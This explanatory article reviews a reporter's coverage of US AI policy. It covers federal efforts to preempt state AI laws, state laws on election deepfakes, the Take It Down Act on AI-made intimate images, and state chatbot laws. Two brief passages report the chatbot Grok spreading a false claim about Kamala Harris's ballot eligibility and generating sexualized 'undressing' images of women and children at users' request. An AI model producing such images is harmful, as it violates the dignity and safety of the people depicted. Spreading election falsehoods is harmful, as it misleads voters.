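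The White House released its plan for AI policy on 23 July 2025. That day, Gross (2025) reported in *Trump’s AI Action Plan removes ‘red tape’ for AI developers* that the plan suggested ending federal funding to states with "burdensome AI regulations". The actual recommendation was narrower. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for State AI Regulation* quotes the full sentence, which concerns only "AI-related Federal funding". Gross did report the plan's assurance that states could still pass laws that were not "unduly restrictive".

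She quoted Trump, Sacks, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Altman, and no critics, the reverse of her choice of sources in early July. Trump told a technology summit that evening that "you can't have three or four states holding you up" and called for a single federal standard. The story is timestamped 1:54 p.m., so States Newsroom must have updated it after his speech. It probably updated the May story too, which is timestamped Thursday but dates the attorneys general's letter to Friday.

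Cruz had said in May that he would include a ten-year moratorium in a separate bill to create a "sandbox" where companies can test AI under relaxed rules. The bill he introduced in September did not ban state regulation, according to Claims Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025). Gross does not appear to have covered that bill. Congress also declined to add a moratorium to the annual defense bill, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). It is unclear whether Gross wrote about that attempt.

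### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. States Newsroom reporters other than Gross wrote the network's main stories about it. *Trump Signs Order Intended to Block States from Regulating AI* (Fischler, 2025) covers the signing, where Trump said companies competing with China needed "one source of approval or disapproval". Madyson Fitzgerald reported state legislators' reactions in *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump’s efforts to stop them* (2025).

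The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. It also allowed the department to withhold broadband money from states with such laws, reviving the threat the Senate had removed in July. The order also told Trump's advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. According to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations*, the draft could not preempt state laws on child safety, data centers and the government's own use of AI.

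An executive order cannot by itself override a state law, which is why Titone called this one "a bunch of hot air." Sacks suggested that the federal government could rely on its power over commerce between states. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge disagreed, citing a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court upheld California's restrictions on the sale of pork, even though they affected farmers elsewhere.

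Six months later, the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money under the order, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*. State legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the year before. But the pressure worked in some Republican states. A Utah AI safety bill stalled after the White House sent legislators a one-sentence memo opposing it, and Florida's House speaker cited Trump's position when his chamber refused to advance Governor Ron DeSantis's AI proposals.

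The administration became more active that summer. In July it published a proposal aimed at state laws it considered ideological, and named Colorado's 2024 law, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August the Justice Department supported xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

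### New bills in Congress

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page framework that called for preempting state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* criticized the framework as thin on details. Technology companies and investors praised it, while legislators in states with strong AI laws objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

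Obernolte and Trahan, who had disagreed about the moratorium, released a joint draft bill in June. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft partly meets Hall's objection, because it offers federal rules in exchange for the state ones and focuses on model development, where the case for uniformity is strongest. Levy reported that it still drew heavy criticism from both parties, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

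Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Later that month, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026).

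Neither draft appears to have become law. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January, after which a preemption bill will need their support as well as Trump's signature. The Justice Department has formed another AI task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases on AI misuse (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

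## State laws on election deepfakes, AI-made sexual images and chatbots

While Congress argued over preemption, states kept passing narrower AI laws, many of them about fake election material, AI-made sexual images and chatbots. Gross wrote three full stories about elections between August 2024 and October 2025. She does not appear to have written one about AI-made sexual images or chatbots, which come up only briefly in her general stories on state AI laws.

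### August 2024: the Cox video and the Utah pilot

Gross began her August story with a deepfake from Utah's bitter Republican primary in June 2024, a short video that appeared to show Governor Spencer Cox admitting to the fraudulent collection of ballot signatures. She also mentioned a fake video of Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, dropping out of the presidential race.

Gross also describes how Grok, the AI chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, gave users a false claim that Kamala Harris had missed the deadline to appear on the ballot in nine states. The claim stayed up for more than a week, millions of people saw it, and five secretaries of state wrote to Musk. Laws on election deepfakes deal with fake images and recordings of people, so they would not normally cover such a mistake.

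Tim Harper, an elections analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, also worried about much smaller operations. Someone could text a voter the night before the election to say that her polling place had moved. The sender could look up her real polling place and mention it to make the message believable, and few other people would see the message.

The Cox video was one reason Utah Valley University started a pilot with SureMark Digital, a company that verifies identities online. The pilot was to run from July 2024 until the presidential inauguration in January 2025, and was free for candidates for Utah's four US House seats and its open Senate seat. Each candidate obtains a credential, which SureMark uses cryptography to tie to the videos and other material the candidate publishes. Anyone with the company's browser extension can click on a video and see a green check if it came from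 the candidate or a red X if it did not.

This check shows who published a video, not whether the events in it happened. A genuine clip filmed by a bystander might also fail it. Brandon Amacher, who directs a technology policy lab at the university, told Gross that fakes work especially well as short videos on TikTok and Instagram Reels. Many people watch those in phone apps, where a browser extension does not help. Gross reported that results were a few months away, but she did not mention the pilot in either of her later election stories.

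Everyone she quoted about the pilot was helping to run it: Amacher, SureMark's chairman Scott Stornetta, and Justin Jones of the university's Herbert Institute. Jones said every campaign they had contacted was enthusiastic, but Gross quoted no candidate. Her remaining source, Michael Kaiser, heads Defending Digital Campaigns, which provides cybersecurity tools to campaigns.

### November 2024: Harper's account of the election

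Three days after the vote, Gross quoted only Harper. He thought people had been too quick to call the effect of generative AI overblown, because several disinformation campaigns had appeared in the final week. His two examples, both from Russia, were a false accusation of sexual misconduct against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice presidential candidate, and what Gross called a deepfake video of election officials ripping up ballots.

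Gross opened the story with Harper's view that AI and the changing "information environment" had "undoubtedly" influenced how voters made decisions. His examples show that people tried to influence voters, but they don't show how many votes changed. None was a local text message like those he had warned about in August, though such messages would be hard to detect.

Harper also cited EagleAI, a database of public voter records. A North Carolina group of 2,000 people was using it to challenge the ballots of voters it considered suspicious, including those who voted from college dorms. The challenges may have threatened people's right to vote, but they had little to do with AI-made content. Harper expected people to remember 2024 as "the influencer election", because podcasters and social media personalities had shaped opinion with few rules on disclosure. Influencers do not have to tell their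 audience that a campaign paid them, though the campaign must report the payment.

### October 2025: weaker federal protection

Some of the advice in Gross's first story was out of date by her third. In 2024, Harper told readers to look for an extra finger or a distorted ear or hairline, and Amacher suggested checking for a blank background. In 2025, Ken Jon Miyachi told Gross that extra fingers and unrealistic backgrounds gave fakes away only in the earliest days of generative AI, and that newer fakes were spreading undetected. He has an interest in saying so because he founded BitMind, which makes software to detect fakes. The rest of the 2024 advice has lasted better because it doesn't depend on flaws in the image. It included searching for a picture on reputable sites, confirming voting information with the state, and asking a suspicious caller about your last conversation.

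The bigger change was that the Trump administration was sharply reducing the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their elections, and had cut funding for a center that helped election officials share information about threats. Harper said state officials were losing trust in the federal agencies. In June 2025, Iranian hackers replaced candidates' photos on an Arizona state website with pictures of Ayatollah Khomeini, and Arizona's secretary of state did not report it to CISA.

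Harper therefore expected the 2026 midterms to look more like 2016, when Russia interfered in the presidential election, than like 2024. He reasoned that federal agencies had shared information about threats quickly in 2024, and that foreign governments might now "feel more empowered to meddle". The cutbacks are good evidence that the defense was weaker, but they are less useful for predicting how much interference there would be, since Russia also tried to interfere in 2024, when the defense was strong.

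Besides Harper and Miyachi, Gross quoted Daniel Trielli, who studies media and democracy at the University of Maryland, and Adam Darrah, a former CIA analyst who works for the cybersecurity company ZeroFox. The only defense of the administration's approach came from Ted Cruz, who accused the Biden administration at a Senate hearing of using CISA to pressure social media companies into acting against lawful speech.

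In August 2026 Axios reported that AI-made attack ads and campaign content were "rampant" and that candidates across the political spectrum were using AI. Harper had recommended in 2024 that AI developers prohibit the use of their tools for political ads, but this evidently did not stop the candidates. His forecast was mainly about foreign interference, so ads by American candidates are a poor test of it, and it remains unconfirmed.

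### Bans and required labels

Gross wrote in both 2024 and 2025 that most state laws on AI in elections either ban AI-made messages and images or require disclaimers. Of the 29 states with laws in effect in August 2026, Axios classified only Minnesota, Texas and Maryland as having bans. The other 26 let a campaign publish a deepfake if it carries a label. None of the three states with bans was among the eight Gross listed under elections in July 2024, although Texas had passed its law in 2019.

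*Regulating Election Deepfakes* (Larkin, 2025) compares the 18 state laws in force by January 2025. Many apply only for a set period before an election, ranging from 30 to 120 days. Some set detailed rules for labeling deepfakes. New Hampshire requires a spoken warning at the start and end of a fake recording and, if the recording is longer than two minutes, at least every two minutes in between. In Colorado, the label's text must be at least as large as the largest other text in the ad. Idaho formally prohibits deepfakes in campaign material but accepts a label as a defense, so in practice its law works like a labeling requirement.

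The legal remedies for a video like the Cox one depend on the state. Utah's labeling law took effect on 1 May 2024, according to WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media*, before the video spread. It allows a court to order the removal of unlabeled material and impose a fine of up to $1,000 per violation. Gross included the law in her July list, but in August she did not report whether anyone had tried to use it.

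In Minnesota, a person who spread a similar video of a candidate within 90 days of an election, without consent and intending to hurt the candidate, could go to jail for up to 90 days. A repeat offender could get five years. The law applies even if the video is labeled. Texas prohibits such videos only in the last 30 days before an election, and its law does not cover sound recordings.

Neither kind of law does much about people who hide their identity, and someone who wants to deceive voters is unlikely to add a label. Larkin found no apparent prosecutions under these laws in the 2024 elections and called them "largely symbolic". The authorities did act on one prominent case that year, which Gross's three election stories did not mention. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the primary. State prosecutors charged the person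 responsible with 26 crimes, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and the Federal Communications Commission imposed a $6 million fine under its caller ID rules. New Hampshire passed its deepfake law only afterwards, so the case gives some support to the moratorium supporters' argument that general laws already cover many harms from AI.

States have kept passing election deepfake laws anyway. Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* lists Maryland as the thirtieth state with one. The National Conference of State Legislatures, whose figures Axios used, counts 31 if the two states with blocked laws are included.

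### The court rulings

Axios reports that courts struck down the California and Hawaii laws under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. For California this is only part of the story. WashU Law explains that the state passed three separate acts in 2024:

- AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made election content. A federal court blocked it in October 2024 on free-speech grounds, at first temporarily.
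- AB 2655, the Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act, fell in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from civil liability for what their users post.
- AB 2355 makes political committees label ads that they have made or substantially altered with AI. WashU Law reports no ruling against it.

The second ruling matters to other states because a legislature can't avoid Section 230 by writing a narrower speech rule. The federal law preempts conflicting state laws, which makes it hard for any state to hold platforms responsible for political deepfakes. States can still regulate the people who make and publish the deepfakes, within the limits of the First Amendment.

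Both states have since tried other approaches. A California law that partly took effect in August 2026 requires disclosure of AI-generated images in general. Hawaii passed a law in July 2026 against using deepfakes of people in ads without their consent.

Minnesota's ban also drew a First Amendment lawsuit from a state representative who had posted deepfakes of Harris and argued that the law violated her right to political speech. According to Larkin, accusations that a misinformation expert had used AI to write an affidavit defending the law then overshadowed the case.

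A bill to prohibit deceptive AI-made media of federal candidates was pending in Congress when Gross wrote in August 2024, and OpenAI had endorsed it. Two years later, Axios reported that House Democrats planned to push for a law on election deepfakes in 2027 if they regained power.

### AI-made sexual images

Gross's July 2024 survey lists two states, Iowa and South Dakota, under computer-generated sexual images, while MultiState had already counted 20 with laws on sexual deepfakes. The Senate Commerce Committee also reported that 20 states had laws explicitly covering deepfakes shared without consent.

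Much of this gap comes from differences in which laws were counted. Gross included only laws that make it a crime to create sexual images of children with AI. MultiState also counted laws that protect adults, such as a new Louisiana law that makes it a crime to distribute or sell AI-made sexual images of another person. Gross's heading was much broader than her list, so a reader could easily have concluded that 48 states had no law on the subject.

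Schools have been one of the main places where people use deepfakes to hurt others. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children's *The deepfake dilemma* describes an Iowa case with 44 victims, all girls, some of whom then had to sit in class next to the boys responsible. Louisiana brought what is thought to be the first prosecution under its deepfake law, over images made at a middle school, according to PBS News' *Rise of deepfake cyberbullying poses a growing problem for schools*.

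The 19th (2025) reported that in mid-2025 every state had a law against sharing real intimate images without consent, but many of those laws did not cover AI-made ones. The federal Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, covers AI-made images. Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains the two things the law does.

First, it criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of a real person without consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or caused it, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish such images is also a crime.

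Second, platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. This duty began on 19 May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the duty covers deepfakes, because the removal section mentions only "intimate visual depictions", while the criminal section names "digital forgeries" separately. The research service thinks a court could reasonably read "intimate visual depictions" to include deepfakes.

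The federal act has no preemption clause, so state laws continue to apply alongside it, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. It does not expressly let victims sue, but New York's law does, for both real and AI-made images. Iowa punishes people for using AI to make sexual images of minors, while the federal act applies only when someone publishes an image or threatens to. The 19th found that few state laws deal directly with offenders who are themselves children.

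Cruz sponsored the act with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and it passed the House by 409 votes to 2. Trump signed it four days after Gross reported on the House moratorium. Congress set a national rule on one AI problem without overriding state laws, in the same month that House Republicans were trying to suspend most state AI laws.

Laws on intimate images have also done better in court than those on political deepfakes. Both restrict speech because of its content, so judges may require the government to show that a law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. The highest courts of six states have upheld their intimate-image laws. Those laws generally protect identifiable people and make exceptions for matters of public concern. A law on election deepfakes can't easily make that exception, because the speech it restricts is political.

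Critics worry more about the removal rule. Someone who posts a lawful picture has no way to contest its removal, and a platform that removes it in good faith is not liable. The libertarian Cato Institute and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image abuse, warned that people could use false complaints to silence others. Copyright law has a similar takedown system, but it lets people contest the removal of their posts and penalizes frivolous claims. In August 2026, Axios reported that advocates said platforms were removing images inconsistently.

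The act is also weaker against companies whose tools make the images. In January 2026, 35 attorneys general demanded that xAI do more to stop Grok from "undressing" women and children at users' request, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026). One analysis had found Grok producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour. Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which xAI is fighting in court, targets the software itself.

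### Chatbots

Gross's only coverage of chatbots appears to be one line about Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's children's bill in her May 2025 comparison of California and Colorado. Gross did not name the bill or describe its rules. States Newsroom also published a full story on chatbots and mental health, *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm*, but Shalina Chatlani of Stateline wrote it.

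The bill, AB 1064 (the LEAD for Kids Act), did not become law. California instead enacted SB 243, according to Rogers (2026), writing for the legislative tracking site BillTrack50. Since January 2026, SB 243 has required companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human and to have a procedure for users in a mental health crisis. For minors, companies must also block sexual content and prompt regular breaks, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). New York's companion chatbot law took effect two months earlier and has similar rules on disclosure and crises, the ABA Journal reports. Nevada and Utah have separate laws on chatbots used for mental health.

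More states, both Republican and Democratic, passed chatbot laws in 2026, including Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). New York and Washington require chatbots to remind users every three hours that they are talking to a machine. In Virginia, two chatbot bills, one about companion chatbots and minors, went to a legislative technology commission for study, according to JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026).

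The states impose similar duties but apply them to different chatbots. California and New York cover systems that simulate a continuing relationship, partly by remembering details about the user. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any publicly available AI service that mainly simulates human conversation, according to Eichen, in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*. A company could therefore owe users of the same chatbot these protections in Nebraska but not in California. The laws in Idaho and Nebraska do not take effect until 1 July 2027. Congress may be less likely to preempt chatbot laws written to protect children than other state AI laws, because Trump told his advisers in a December 2025 order to leave child safety out of their preemption proposal.
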